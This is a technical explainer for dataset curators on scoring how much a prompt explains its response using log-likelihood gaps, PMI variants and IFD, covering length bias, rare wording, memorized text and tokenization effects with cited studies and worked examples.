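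Longer prompts have more information to contribute. Hilberg's hypothesis, as stated in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026), is that the mutual information between two neighbouring windows of text keeps growing as both get longer, though more slowly than the windows themselves. A summary of a long report may therefore draw on the prompt right up to its last line. Some short prompts also affect the end of the response. If the request ends with "sign it from Priya", the largest token gap may be on the response's last word.

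### Measurements along the response

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured how a prompt's influence changes with token position. They had the base model Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then scored the same tokens again under other prompts. One was a rewording of the original request, and another presented the poem and asked for a rating.

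Changing the request from writing to rating moved the token probabilities by 0.034 on average, compared with 0.010 for rewording it. An exponential curve fitted to the writing-to-rating difference from token 10 onwards falls from 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100. Its final level is uncertain, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.0165. In four other models the difference also started high and fell, but in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 it stayed above the level for reworded prompts.

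For a curator, this is indirect evidence. Both prompts named the animal, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly knowledge of the topic stops mattering. It also measured differences in probability, which can hide most of a gap in log probability. A token that goes from 0.001 to 0.1 and one that goes from 0.5 to 0.599 both gain 0.099, but the first adds 4.6 nats to the gap and the second adds only 0.18.

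Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, placed the same human-written text after two different prompts and compared the model's internal activations at each point in the text. In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, beyond the first layers, the difference in activations shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the distance from the prompt and α is between 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, moving ten times as far from the prompt cuts the difference to about a quarter.

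This decay happens partly because attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, is spread over more text as the response grows. If a model attended equally to every token, a 20-token prompt would get half of its attention 20 tokens into the response and 9% after 200. Trained models don't attend equally, but when Xiang raised the attention on prompt tokens to cancel this dilution, the decay stopped in models early in training.

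These results leave open whether the total gap levels off in long responses. Xiang proves an upper bound on how much the prompt can change each next-token prediction. The bound shrinks with distance, but its sum over all positions grows without limit. The bound is also too loose to be informative at the lengths in the experiments.

The measured exponents don't settle this either. If token gaps fell as t^−0.6, like the activations, lengthening a response from 20 to 200 tokens would raise the total gap about threefold and lower the per-token gap by about 70%. But for small changes in a model's predictions, the expected gap on text the model would write is proportional to the square of the change. Token gaps would then fall as t^−1.2, and the total would level off while the per-token gap still shrank.

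A prompt may influence a real response for longer than it influenced Xiang's continuations, which were Wikipedia passages written without reference to the prompts. The answer to a five-part question, for example, keeps referring back to the question. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

One can easily measure the gap on one's own data by computing each token's change in log-probability and averaging the changes at each position across responses of at least 200 tokens. If shorter responses were included, only the long ones would contribute to the later positions, so the averages would mix the effect of token position with that of response length.

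### When the total gap needs no correction

If the question is whether a response belongs to its prompt at all, the total gap is the natural measure, and dividing it by length discards evidence. Suppose that 1% of the responses in a dataset have been swapped at random, so the odds that a given response is in its right place are 99 to 1. If the likelihoods are accurate, the odds after scoring are

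99 × exp(G)

If the prior odds are about 100 to 1 that a response is in the right place, the effect of a per-token gap of −0.05 nats depends on the response's length. Over 200 tokens, the gap adds up to −10 nats, which changes the odds to more than 200 to 1 that the response is in the wrong place. Over 10 tokens, it adds up to only −0.5 nats, which leaves odds of about 60 to 1 that the response is in the right place.

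By this test, A, B and C all clearly match their prompts, and the difference between 10 and 40 nats hardly matters. The test's weakness is that small errors also add up across tokens. If a scoring model overstates the gap by 0.05 nats per token, perhaps because the stand-in for the prompt makes all ordinary answers look unlikely, a 200-token response scores 10 nats too high.

### What averaging corrects and what it leaves

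Ranking pairs by how strongly they depend on the prompt is a different task, and there the usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens. Lee and colleagues do this when they score steps of mathematical solutions. They average the log-probability of each candidate answer over its tokens, so that a long correct answer and a short wrong one can be compared. (Averaging over bytes is an alternative when tokenizers differ.)

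Averaging would remove the effect of length if every token contributed about the same amount. When later tokens contribute less, it overcorrects. Response A has a gap of 10 nats over 10 tokens. Adding 190 tokens of relevant explanation that contribute 0.05 nats each raises the total gap to 19.5 nats but lowers the per-token gap from 1.0 to 0.10. The perplexity ratio rises from 0.37 to 0.91. If the added tokens have a mean loss of 1.0 without the prompt, the loss ratio also rises, from 0.67 to 0.91.

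A curator who keeps high-IFD pairs would now favour the longer version, although its opening depends on the prompt as much as before. Selection by high IFD may therefore overlap with choosing the longest responses, which Jia and colleagues use as a baseline. The overlap will depend on the dataset and the scoring model, so it is worth measuring before any training. Two useful measures are the rank correlation between IFD and token count, and the share of the top 5% by IFD that is also in the longest 5%.

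Averages over few tokens are also noisier. If token gaps varied independently and by the same amount in every response, the standard error of the per-token gap would be 4.5 times as large for a 10-token response as for a 200-token one. Short responses would then be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, even if their typical score were the same as that of long responses.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, provide evidence that averaging over tokens does not fully remove the effect of length from a related score, perplexity. They took data for mid-training, a stage between a model's general training and its instruction tuning, and grouped the records by length. They then sampled up to 1,000 records from each 10,000-token interval and compared the average scores from several selection methods. The perplexity score dropped sharply as records got longer, even though it was calculated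 from the loss per token. A second method, which compares word patterns with those of a high-quality sample, gave short records high scores and records near the 128,000-token limit very low ones.

Length may not explain the whole drop, because the longest records include many transcripts of AI agents using tools, and their repetitive formatting could account for part of it. The perplexity score also uses only one likelihood, and some of its dependence on length might cancel in a gap between two likelihoods. But a curator cannot assume this, because the two likelihoods may change with length at different rates.

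### Length bands

A more direct remedy is to compare responses only with others of similar length. A curator might sort the data into bands of 1–20, 21–50, 51–100, 101–200 and more than 200 tokens, then drop the lowest-scoring 10% of each. This requires the gap to be roughly stable within each band, but assumes nothing else about how it changes with length.

Dropping the same share of every length band ignores differences in quality between bands. Suppose 30% of the shortest responses are mismatched but only 5% of the longest, and the score ranks every mismatched response below every matched one. Dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of each band leaves 22% of the remaining short responses mismatched and discards matched long responses equal to 5% of their band. Setting a separate share for each band would fix this, but the curator would need to inspect a sample from each band to choose the shares.

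No experiment described here tests length bands for the gap, but *MIRA* includes a similar comparison. Wang, Du and colleagues used trained models to score code-related data for quality, then kept half of the data using each of three kinds of cutoff. A single cutoff for all the data led to an average benchmark score of 61.8. Separate cutoffs for five groups of related sources gave 64.2, and separate cutoffs for all 21 sources gave 62.9. Random sampling within each source gave 63.2, so the single cutoff did worse than using no quality score. The researchers suggest that cutoffs for individual sources are noisier, which would be a reason to avoid very narrow length bands too. The top three scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance.

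### Regressing length out

Regression replaces the bands with a smooth curve. The curator fits the typical score at each length, usually against the logarithm of the token count, and ranks responses by how far they lie above or below the curve. If a typical 10-token response has a per-token gap of 1.2 nats and a typical 200-token response has 0.15, then A is 0.2 below the curve and B and C are 0.05 above it, so B and C now rank above A, reversing their order by per-token gap.

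A simpler version divides the total gap by N raised to an exponent. An exponent of 0 gives the total gap, and an exponent of 1 gives the per-token gap. A value in between suits data where the total grows more slowly than the length. The curator can choose the exponent that brings the score's correlation with length close to zero.

Both versions remove everything that correlates with length, including real differences. If the long responses in a dataset are mostly essays that would fit many prompts, the curve will be low for long responses and the essays will look normal. The adjusted score also depends on the rest of the dataset. Adding a batch of long mismatched responses lowers the curve for all long responses, which makes the mismatched ones harder to catch. Adjusted scores from different datasets therefore aren't comparable, and the curve needs refitting whenever the data change. A straight-line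 fit also leaves the extra noise in short responses, unless the curator divides each difference by the typical spread at that length.

### Scoring only some of the tokens

Another option is to score only the first 20 or so tokens, where the prompt usually matters most. All responses of at least that length then contribute the same number of terms, and scoring takes less compute.

Scoring only the opening of a response can mislead, because openings are often the least representative part. Many begin with a stock phrase such as "Sure, here are some ideas", which gives little evidence of how well the response matches the prompt. Others repeat the question, which produces a large gap between the conditional and marginal likelihoods before the answer begins. This method also fails to detect when a response starts on the right subject and drifts, or answers the first half of a request and ignores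 the second. Responses shorter than the cutoff still have fewer terms than the rest.

*T-SHIRT* selects tokens by how much the instruction changes their log-probability, in either direction, rather than by their position. It ranks all response tokens in the dataset this way and keeps the top 50% or 75%. It then scores each response by the perplexity ratio over its remaining tokens. This prevents a long run of unaffected tokens from diluting the average.

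How much discarding tokens corrects for length depends on how the discarded tokens are spread across responses. If every response lost a quarter of its tokens, all with gaps near zero, each response's average gap per token would grow by about a third and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking changes only when some responses lose a larger share of their tokens than others.

The paper tested this step by training on the selected 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4. The average over six benchmarks rose from 60.0 with ordinary IFD to 60.7 with this step for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 70.5 to 70.8 for Qwen-2.5-7B. These gains are small, and benchmark averages don't show whether the new score depends less on length.

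Dropping the unaffected tokens also discards information about relatedness. Suppose five topic words in a 100-token response gain 2 nats each from the prompt, and the other 95 tokens would fit almost any prompt. The average gap over those five words is 2 nats per token, the same as for a response in which every token gains 2 nats.

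## How rare and generic wording changes the score

Two responses of equal length that fit their prompts equally well can get very different scores because one uses common wording and the other uses rare wording. Part of the difference comes from a limit on the total gap between the conditional and marginal likelihoods, and part comes from errors in estimating small probabilities.

### The limit set by the marginal likelihood

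No probability exceeds 1, so log p(y|x) is at most zero, and

total gap = log p(y|x) − log p(y) ≤ −log p(y)

Suppose about one reply in 150 in a dataset is "Yes, that's right", which makes its marginal likelihood e⁻⁵. This reply can't have a gap of more than 5 nats, whatever the prompt, while a string with a marginal likelihood of e⁻⁶⁰ can have a gap of up to 60 nats.

The rare string can score higher than the stock reply even when its gap is far below its limit. Suppose the stock reply follows "17 is a prime number, isn't it?" and has a probability of 0.9 there, which gives a gap of 4.9 nats. The rare string is a garbled list of printer part numbers that follows a question about printers. The question makes the list 22,000 times as likely, which is a gap of 10 nats, but the list's probability is still only e⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 5 × 10²¹. Ranking by total gap puts this list well above a correct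 answer with a probability of 0.9.

A curator who keeps only pairs with a total gap above 10 nats therefore drops every response whose marginal likelihood is above one in 22,000, whatever the prompt. In alignment data, these can include short confirmations, one-word classifications and standard refusals. Rare wording doesn't guarantee a high score, since a rare string after an unrelated prompt should still score about zero. It also isn't a sign of a bad response, because almost any good answer of a few sentences is a rare string.

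Word pairs behave the same way. *Multilingual Multiword Expressions* (2016) explains that if one word is always followed by a certain second word, their PMI reduces to −log of the second word's frequency. That is 6.9 nats if the second word makes up one in 1,000 words and 13.8 nats if it makes up one in a million, even though the second word always follows the first in both cases. On some datasets of human answers, label frequency accounts for most of the PMI ranking.

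### Why errors in small probabilities matter more

When the probabilities come from counts, one coincidence can give a rare word the highest score. In an invented corpus of a million word pairs, "tropical" occurs 100 times. "Rain" occurs 1,000 times, 50 of them next to "tropical", and scores 6.2 nats. A misspelling that occurs only once, next to "tropical", scores 9.2 nats. *Extraction of V-N-Collocations from Text Corpora*, a study of German verb-noun pairs, warns about such cases and suggests a minimum frequency or a significance test such as a t-test.

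A language model can score a response it has never seen, but its log-probabilities are still very sensitive to small errors when the probability is low. If the model underestimates a token's probability by 0.00009, the effect on the log-probability is negligible when the true value is 0.5, but the log-probability is 2.3 nats too low when the true value is 0.0001.

Some of this error cancels in the gap because the same model supplies both likelihoods. Suppose the remaining error has a standard deviation of 10% of −log p(y). That is 0.5 nats for the stock reply and 6 nats for the rare string, which is more than the stock reply's maximum score of 5 nats. If the errors were normally distributed, about 200 of 1,000 equally rare responses unrelated to their prompts would score above 5 nats. Keeping only the highest-scoring responses therefore selects for rare ones whose marginal likelihood the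 model has underestimated.

### Corrections from research on word association

In 2009, Gerlof Bouma proposed normalized PMI, which divides PMI by the largest value it can take for a pair with the same joint probability:

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / −log p(x, y)

NPMI is 1 if x and y never occur apart and 0 if they are independent, and it approaches −1 for pairs that almost never occur together. With prompts and responses, the denominator equals −log p(x) − log p(y|x), so the score again depends on the prompt's probability. If both prompts in the example have a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, the stock reply's NPMI is 0.12 and the garbled list's is 0.11, which is the right order by a small margin. The stock reply's NPMI could not exceed 5/40, or 0.125, even if the prompt made the reply certain.

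Dividing by −log p(y) instead gives the share of its limit that a response reaches, which is one minus the loss ratio. The stock reply reaches 98% of its limit and the garbled list 17%. However, −log p(y) can be close to zero for very predictable text, and small errors then change the score a lot.

Positive PMI replaces every negative value with zero:

PPMI(x, y) = max(PMI(x, y), 0)

Replacing negative PMI values with zero is useful in tables of word counts, where most pairs never occur and have a PMI of minus infinity. But Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, point out that it keeps the bias towards rare words. It also discards the negative values, which are the most useful part of the scale for a curator, so a mismatched response at −10 nats would get the same score as a generic one at zero.

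The correction that Levy and colleagues recommend is to smooth the marginal probabilities. They raise each count to a power α, usually 0.75, before dividing by the total:

p_α(y) = count(y)^α / Σ count(y′)^α

If one item occurs 9,999 times and another occurs once, smoothing raises the rare item's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.001. This lowers the rare item's PMI by 2.3 nats and barely changes the common item's.

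They tested this on word vectors built from English Wikipedia, using six sets of human similarity ratings and two sets of analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest". Smoothing never lowered positive PMI's score on these eight tests, and raised it by about 3 points on average and 9.2 at most. It raised the scores of vectors trained with word2vec's skip-gram, a neural method, by only 0.3 points on average. The researchers suggest that positive PMI gains more because smoothing reduces the influence of rare words.

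Most full-length responses occur only once, so their counts are no use. But the same exponent can go on a likelihood. If p(y)^α / Z replaces p(y), where Z makes the values sum to one, the score becomes

log p(y|x) − α log p(y) + log Z

Z is the same for every response, so this gives the same ranking as subtracting only a fraction α of the log marginal likelihood.

### Subtracting a fraction of the log marginal

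Dialogue researchers came to the same formula by another route. When a program generates text, its decoding method decides which of the possible outputs to produce. In their work on dull replies, Li and colleagues chose the reply with the highest value of

log p(y|x) − λ log p(y)

After training on film subtitles, the baseline, which used λ = 0, produced one of four stock lines, such as "I don't know" or "Oh my god", in 32% of its replies.

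Subtracting the marginal term penalizes fluent text along with dull text, because both are likely without a prompt. The researchers found that some ungrammatical replies won even with λ below 1, although their low conditional likelihood should in theory have ruled them out. They therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence, and added a term that rewards length. The results still include some odd replies, such as "Blue!", the highest-ranked answer to "What is your name?", and "Long.", which came third for "How old are you?"

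On the subtitle data, the method raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human reply, from 1.28 to 1.74, and more than tripled the number of different words as a share of all words produced. On Twitter conversations, it raised BLEU from 4.31 to 4.86.

A second version first listed replies that were likely given the prompt, then reranked them by how well each one predicted the prompt. This scored 5.22 on Twitter but only 1.44 on the subtitles, where the researchers say the initial lists were too dull. Since every candidate was already a probable reply, the final choice was likely to be grammatical. A curator can't assume the same of responses collected from elsewhere.

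The table shows the main scores for the two invented responses. It omits the smoothing constant log Z because it doesn't affect the ranking.

| Score | Stock reply | Garbled list |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, −log p(y) | 5 | 60 |
| Total gap (λ = 1) | 4.9 | 10 |
| λ = 0.75 | 3.6 | −5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 2.4 | −20 |
| Normalized PMI | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Share of the upper limit | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Any λ below about 0.91 ranks the stock reply first. But the best value depends on the data, and these two responses were invented to make the problem obvious.

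In *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking*, King and Flanigan (2023) used a fraction to choose among finished outputs, which is closer to what a curator does. Their task was to turn a customer's request, such as dinner near a hotel, into a line of Python that records what the customer wants. OpenAI's Codex generated candidates, and the researchers rescored the five most likely. To estimate the marginal likelihood, they used a second prompt whose worked examples put outputs before inputs, so the model could score an output without seeing the request. They report that fractions between 0 and 1 worked better than 1.

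Rescoring was slightly more accurate than generating the most likely token at each step. It raised accuracy from 56.1% to 57.9% with 5% of the training dialogues available as examples, and from 46.0% to 46.7% with none. Both tests used only 200 dialogues, so the smaller difference could easily be chance.

King and Flanigan also set a minimum for the marginal likelihood, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, because some estimates were extremely low. This caps the total gap at 11.5 to 16.1 nats. The minimum works for short lines of code, but the likelihood of an ordinary response with a loss of 2 nats per token falls below 10⁻⁷ after nine tokens. Nearly all long responses would therefore get the same marginal likelihood, and the score would rank them by conditional likelihood alone.

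Fractional subtraction has a similar problem with length. The score equals λ times the total gap plus (1 − λ) log p(y|x), and the second term falls with every token. Responses A and B from the earlier comparison of length corrections have total gaps of 10 and 40 nats. With λ = 0.75, A scores 2.5 and B, which has 200 tokens, scores −35. A decoder can correct for this with a length term because it compares replies to one prompt. A curator who ranks a whole dataset would need per-token averages or comparisons within length bands.

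### The plausibility cut-off

Another way to keep out rare nonsense is to require a minimum conditional probability before comparing ratios. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) did this for a related score, the log-probability under a large model minus that under a small one. The small model's input included only the last token of the prompt, so the difference partly reflected what the prompt contributed.

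In one of their examples, the text so far is about Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, and a good next token is "1961". The token "NetMessage" makes no sense there, and the large model gives it a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹. But the small model gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so "NetMessage" gets the highest log-probability difference of any token, 10.6 nats. The opposite error affects easy tokens. After "unic", both models give the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so the correct token gets a difference of only 0.0006.

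The cut-off handles both cases by admitting a token only if its probability under the large model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. "NetMessage" fails this test. After "unic", only the correct ending passes, so its low difference no longer matters.

Removing the cut-off ruined the output. With GPT-2 XL as the large model, MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. A decoder searches the whole vocabulary at every step, so it will find any token whose ratio is too high. A curator chooses from a fixed set of responses, most of them written as answers, so the damage should be smaller. But keeping only the top few percent of a large dataset also selects for extreme ratios.

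The same rule would be too strict for individual tokens in finished responses, because people often choose unlikely words. If each token in a good response had an independent 95% chance of passing, only about one good 200-token response in 29,000 would pass at every token. A curator could instead set a maximum for a response's mean loss given the prompt, then rank the remaining responses by their gap. That maximum would have excluded the garbled list in the earlier example if the list was short enough for its 50 nats of loss to give a high mean.

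Li and colleagues also scored finished text from Wikipedia articles. The large model gave human text an average log-probability of −3.20 per token, lower than the −2.93 for text it had sampled and the −0.79 for repetitive text. The difference between the models' log-probabilities averaged 0.62 nats per token for human text, 0.59 for sampled text and 0.21 for repetitive text. This difference was good at identifying repetition, but the close averages for human and sampled text suggest that it would be much less reliable for telling human text from fluent sampled text.

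### When subtraction helps and when it overrides a good answer

In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) found that claims in a summary that the source document doesn't support tend to begin where the model's next-token probabilities have high entropy, which means high uncertainty. Their explanation is that the model then favors words that are common in general. They therefore subtract a fraction λ of the marginal term only when the entropy exceeds a threshold.

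The fitted fractions were 0.13 for a model trained from scratch and 0.66 for BART, a pretrained model. Using PMI at every step lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, by 3.13%, while using it only at uncertain steps lowered ROUGE-L by 0.977%. Evidence that the summaries became more accurate is mixed. One automatic measure of factual support rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the model trained from scratch and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART. Another fell from 0.221 to 0.193 for the model trained from scratch and from 0.232 to 0.227 for BART. The researchers put more trust in the measure that rose because its developers trained it on the same kind of summaries. The researchers also tuned the method on part of the test set.

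More specific text can be less accurate. In one of their examples, the article describes a driver who killed a man on a motorbike. The ordinary summary mentions the death of a man, while the one produced with PMI says that the driver crashed into a car and killed a couple. A follow-up, *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024), keeps the PMI approach but conditions the marginal term on the domain, much as the domain premise does for multiple-choice questions.

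The uncertainty rule could also help with finished responses. Suppose a response says "Buenos Airship", and the model gives that ending a probability of one in a million both with and without the prompt. The token's gap is zero, so the mistake doesn't affect the total gap. But the model gives "Aires" nearly all the probability, so entropy is low and the token's log-probability of −13.8 counts almost in full under the uncertainty rule. None of these studies tested this on instruction data.

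Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, used subtraction to make models rely more on a supplied document. Their method, context-aware decoding, compares predictions with and without the document c, while the question x stays in both:

score = (1 + α) log p(y|c, x) − α log p(y|x)

Dividing by 1 + α shows that this too subtracts only a fraction, α/(1 + α). The paper used α = 0.5 for summaries, which gives a third, and α = 1 for questions where the document contradicts what the model has learned, which gives a half.

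The gains were large in the second setting. NQ-Swap is a test that replaces the correct answer in a document with a random name, which the model should then give as its answer. LLaMA-30B did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the subtraction. On the same kind of question with unaltered documents, its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. The method favours whatever the document supports, true or false, as one would expect from a measure of relatedness.

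Recent work has focused on cases where the document adds nothing and the subtraction does harm. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and gave it a passage naming Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly with and without the passage, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. Two refinements from 2025, AdaCAD and CoCoA, made the same mistake. This happened even though AdaCAD adjusts the strength of the subtraction to how much the passage changes the predictions, and CoCoA also considers the model's confidence.

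For example, suppose the passage lowers Gambon's probability from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises Harris's from 0.1 to 0.3 because it mentions him. Gambon is the likelier answer both with and without the passage, but his log ratio is −0.3 and Harris's is 1.1, so Harris gets the higher score when α = 1.

Tao and Agrawal instead keep the prediction made without the passage when it is confident and the passage changes little. Otherwise they use the prediction made with the passage if that is confident, and subtract only if it isn't. They report that subtraction is rarely necessary. For a curator, the Dumbledore case means that a correct response can have a gap near or below zero when the scoring model gives it a high marginal likelihood, so it helps to check whether the conditional likelihood is also high before dropping the pair.

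### Memorized text

Text that the scoring model has memorized is an extreme case. The model can predict it without the prompt, so p(y) is high and the gap cannot be large, even if the text is exactly what the prompt asked for.

Suppose the prompt is "Print the MIT License" and the response is the standard text of that software licence, about 220 tokens long. Without the prompt, the first five tokens might have a total loss of 10 nats. The rest of the text is then easy to predict, so the other 215 tokens have a loss of 0.01 nats each. With the prompt, all 220 tokens have a loss of 0.01 nats each. The total gap, which comes from the first five tokens, is just under 10 nats, or 0.045 nats per token. An ordinary response of the same length with a loss of 2 nats per token without the prompt could have a gap of up to 440 nats.

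The two versions of IFD differ sharply for the licence. The perplexity ratio is 0.96, which suggests that the prompt hardly helps. The loss ratio is 0.18, because the prompt removes most of an already small loss. A curator who keeps high-IFD pairs would probably keep the licence under the first version and drop it under the second. Song lyrics, famous speeches, standard disclaimers and much-copied code should show a similar difference.

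The decoding experiments offer some indirect evidence of how much memorized text affects both likelihoods. Shi and colleagues used MemoTrap, a test in which a model must end a well-known saying with an unusual word, such as "early" after "Better late than". LLaMA-30B did so 25.8% of the time with ordinary decoding and 50.6% with the subtraction. Across OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the gain from the subtraction increased with size, which Shi and colleagues interpret as a sign that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. A larger scoring model may therefore estimate most likelihoods better but still produce small gaps for a greater number of memorized responses.

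The subtraction lowered scores in only one set of Shi and colleagues' results, which also involved familiar data. FLAN-T5 had already been trained on the Natural Questions dataset, and its accuracy there fell from 81.8% to 80.3% for the 3-billion-parameter version and from 85.5% to 82.5% for the 11-billion-parameter version. They attribute the drops to the earlier training but didn't test that explanation.

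Familiarity doesn't always shrink the gap. Oyama and colleagues found that further training on Tulu 3 raised a small model's mean gap on that dataset. The effect probably depends on whether the text appeared in training with its prompt, as in instruction tuning, or in many different places, as a licence does.

Changing the stand-in for the prompt only partly solves the problem. An unrelated prompt makes the opening of the licence less likely, which raises the gap, but the model still predicts the rest easily after a few words. A simple precaution is to set aside responses whose loss without the prompt is very low, perhaps below 0.2 nats per token, and check a sample by hand. Scoring the pair in reverse may also help. The licence text makes a request for the MIT License much more likely, and the reverse gap, log p(x|y) − log p(x), doesn't depend on how well the model has memorized the licence.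 The reverse gap still can't exceed −log p(x), so a very common prompt will score low in that direction.

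## How tokenization changes the score

Before a model can score a response, a program called a tokenizer must split it into tokens. The same text can be split in more than one way, and splitting it carelessly can change the gap between the conditional and marginal log-likelihoods by more than 10 nats.

### How the same response gets two different splits

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A similar algorithm, WordPiece, merges the pair with the highest PMI instead. Common words become single tokens, and rare words stay in pieces. The pieces stay in the vocabulary after a merge, so "The" could be one token or "T" followed by "he". The tokenizer always produces the same version, called the canonical tokenization,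 and the model rarely sees any other in training.

In English, a word's token usually includes the space before it, so " Yes" and "Yes" are different tokens with different probabilities. Suppose a prompt ends in "Answer:" and a space separates it from the response "Yes". A script that tokenizes the prompt and response as one string will score " Yes". If the script then tokenizes the response alone for the empty-prompt pass, it will score "Yes". The difference between the two log-likelihoods includes the difference between these tokens, which is unrelated to whether the response fits the prompt. Newlines cause the same problem, because if the prompt ends with one and the response begins with one, the tokenizer may merge them into a single token that belongs wholly to neither.

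The opposite mistake is to put the space at the end of the prompt. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model assigned " one" a probability of 0.98. Adding a space to the end of the prompt reduced the probability of "one" to 5 × 10⁻⁷, a loss of 14.5 nats.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such losses are so large. If a prompt ends in "natural language processin", the obvious next letter is "g", but Llama 3.2 1B gives it a probability of only 0.002. In training, "processing" was always a single token, so the pieces "process" and "in" are strong evidence that the next letter is something else.

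Ending the prompt on a complete word avoids this in English, but not in every kind of text. Xu and colleagues counted how often a word boundary falls inside a token. In Chinese, 14% to 25% of boundaries did, depending on the tokenizer. In German, where they also counted boundaries inside compound words, the range was 3% to 38%. In code, 50% to 68% of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for six of the seven tokenizers.

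They then asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them its beginning, cut at one of these boundaries. For Qwen3-32B, the log-probability of the correct next token was on average 7.5 nats lower in Chinese and code, and 6.6 nats lower in German, than when the cut fell between tokens. Larger models did no better than small ones. These cuts were in the middle of sentences, so the rates are little evidence of how often a response begins in the middle of a token. Xu and colleagues also note that chat formats generally avoid the problem because special tokens separate the prompt from the response.

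### Scoring the same tokens twice

To fix this, the code should tokenize the response once, on its own, and append the same tokens to the tokenized prompt in one pass and to the tokenized stand-in in the other. It should never convert the joined tokens back into text and retokenize them.

The boundary between context and response should also be equally natural in both passes. In a chat format, the same marker can come before the response in both. With a base model, both contexts can end in "Answer:", with the space at the start of the response. If an awkward boundary lowers the first token's log-probability by 8 nats in both passes, the reduction cancels, but if it does so only after the prompt, the gap is 8 nats too low even though the tokens are identical.

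If a model wrote the responses, it may have split the text into tokens differently than the tokenizer would. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, converted sampled responses to text and back to tokens. This changed up to 5.2% of responses but at most 0.08% of tokens. A curator can therefore usually work from the text, as long as the conditional and marginal likelihoods are computed on the same response tokens.

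Tokenization can still affect the score when the tokens are identical. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) measured how much probability a string loses when it is two tokens instead of one. A tokenizer adds tokens to its vocabulary in order until it reaches a size limit, so they compared strings just inside the limit with similar strings just outside it. Being a single token raised a string's log-probability by 2.88 nats in a model with 57 million parameters and by about 1 nat in a model with 850 million.

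If splitting a word into two tokens lowers its log-probability equally with and without the prompt, the gap does not change. But when the prompt makes the word nearly certain, splitting it may lower its log-probability much less with the prompt than without, which widens the gap. Suppose a word's log-probability is close to zero with the prompt either way, but without the prompt it is −7.7 as one token and −10.6 as two. Splitting the word then raises the gap from about 7.7 to about 10.6 nats. Lesci and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of split strings varied far more between contexts than those of unsplit strings, though they did not measure gaps.

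How well a model copies a word from the prompt also depends on how the word is split into tokens. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) measured the loss on words that occur more than once in a document. In held-out news, the average loss was 4.2 nats at a word's first occurrence. At later occurrences it was 2.6 nats if the word was split the same way as before and 16.7 nats if it was split differently. Many of the different splits were ones the tokenizer would rarely choose, which exaggerates the contrast. A smaller effect could occur when a response opens with a rare name from the prompt, because the name may have a leading space in the prompt but not in the response, and so be split differently. The conditional likelihood would then reflect only some of the benefit of copying.

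### Averages per token and per byte

Suppose two scoring models each give a 48-byte response a total gap of 12 nats, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15. The gap per token is 1.2 nats with 10 tokens and 0.8 with 15, while the gap per byte is 0.25 nats for both. The perplexity version of IFD is 0.30 with 10 tokens and 0.45 with 15. The loss version is the same for any token count because the count cancels in the ratio.

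EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization*, which covers test scoring, explains that two models can assign the same likelihood to every string and still get different averages per token if their tokenizers differ. EleutherAI's evaluation software therefore reports scores based on the total log-likelihood and the average per byte, but not the average per token.

The problem also arises with a single scoring model, because some kinds of text need more tokens than others. Suppose an English response and its translation each have a total gap of 12 nats, but the English takes 12 tokens and the translation 30. The per-token gap is then 1.0 nats for the English and 0.4 for the translation, which gives perplexity ratios of 0.37 and 0.67. A curator who keeps high-IFD pairs would favour the translation only because the tokenizer splits that language into smaller pieces. Languages with little training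 data tend to need the most tokens for the same content, so this could noticeably change the mix of languages in the selected data.

The per-token score for a number depends on how the tokenizer splits its digits. Some tokenizers give every digit its own token, while others group up to three digits. A 12-digit account number copied from the prompt might have a total gap of 24 nats between its conditional and marginal log-likelihoods under either scheme, which is 2 nats per token with single digits and 6 with groups of three.

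Averaging per byte removes the dependence on the tokenizer, but the result still depends on the language's script. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Devanagari letter or common Chinese character three. A Hindi response therefore tends to have a lower gap per byte than an English one with the same total gap and the same number of letters. Comparing responses only within one language avoids this.

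Averaging the score over bytes gives deeply nested code a lower score than flat code that depends just as much on its prompt. Eight spaces of indentation count as eight bytes, even if the tokenizer makes them a single token. They are usually predictable with or without the prompt, so they add almost nothing to the gap between the conditional and marginal log-likelihoods but still lower the average. A curator could leave indentation out of the byte count or rank code separately from prose.

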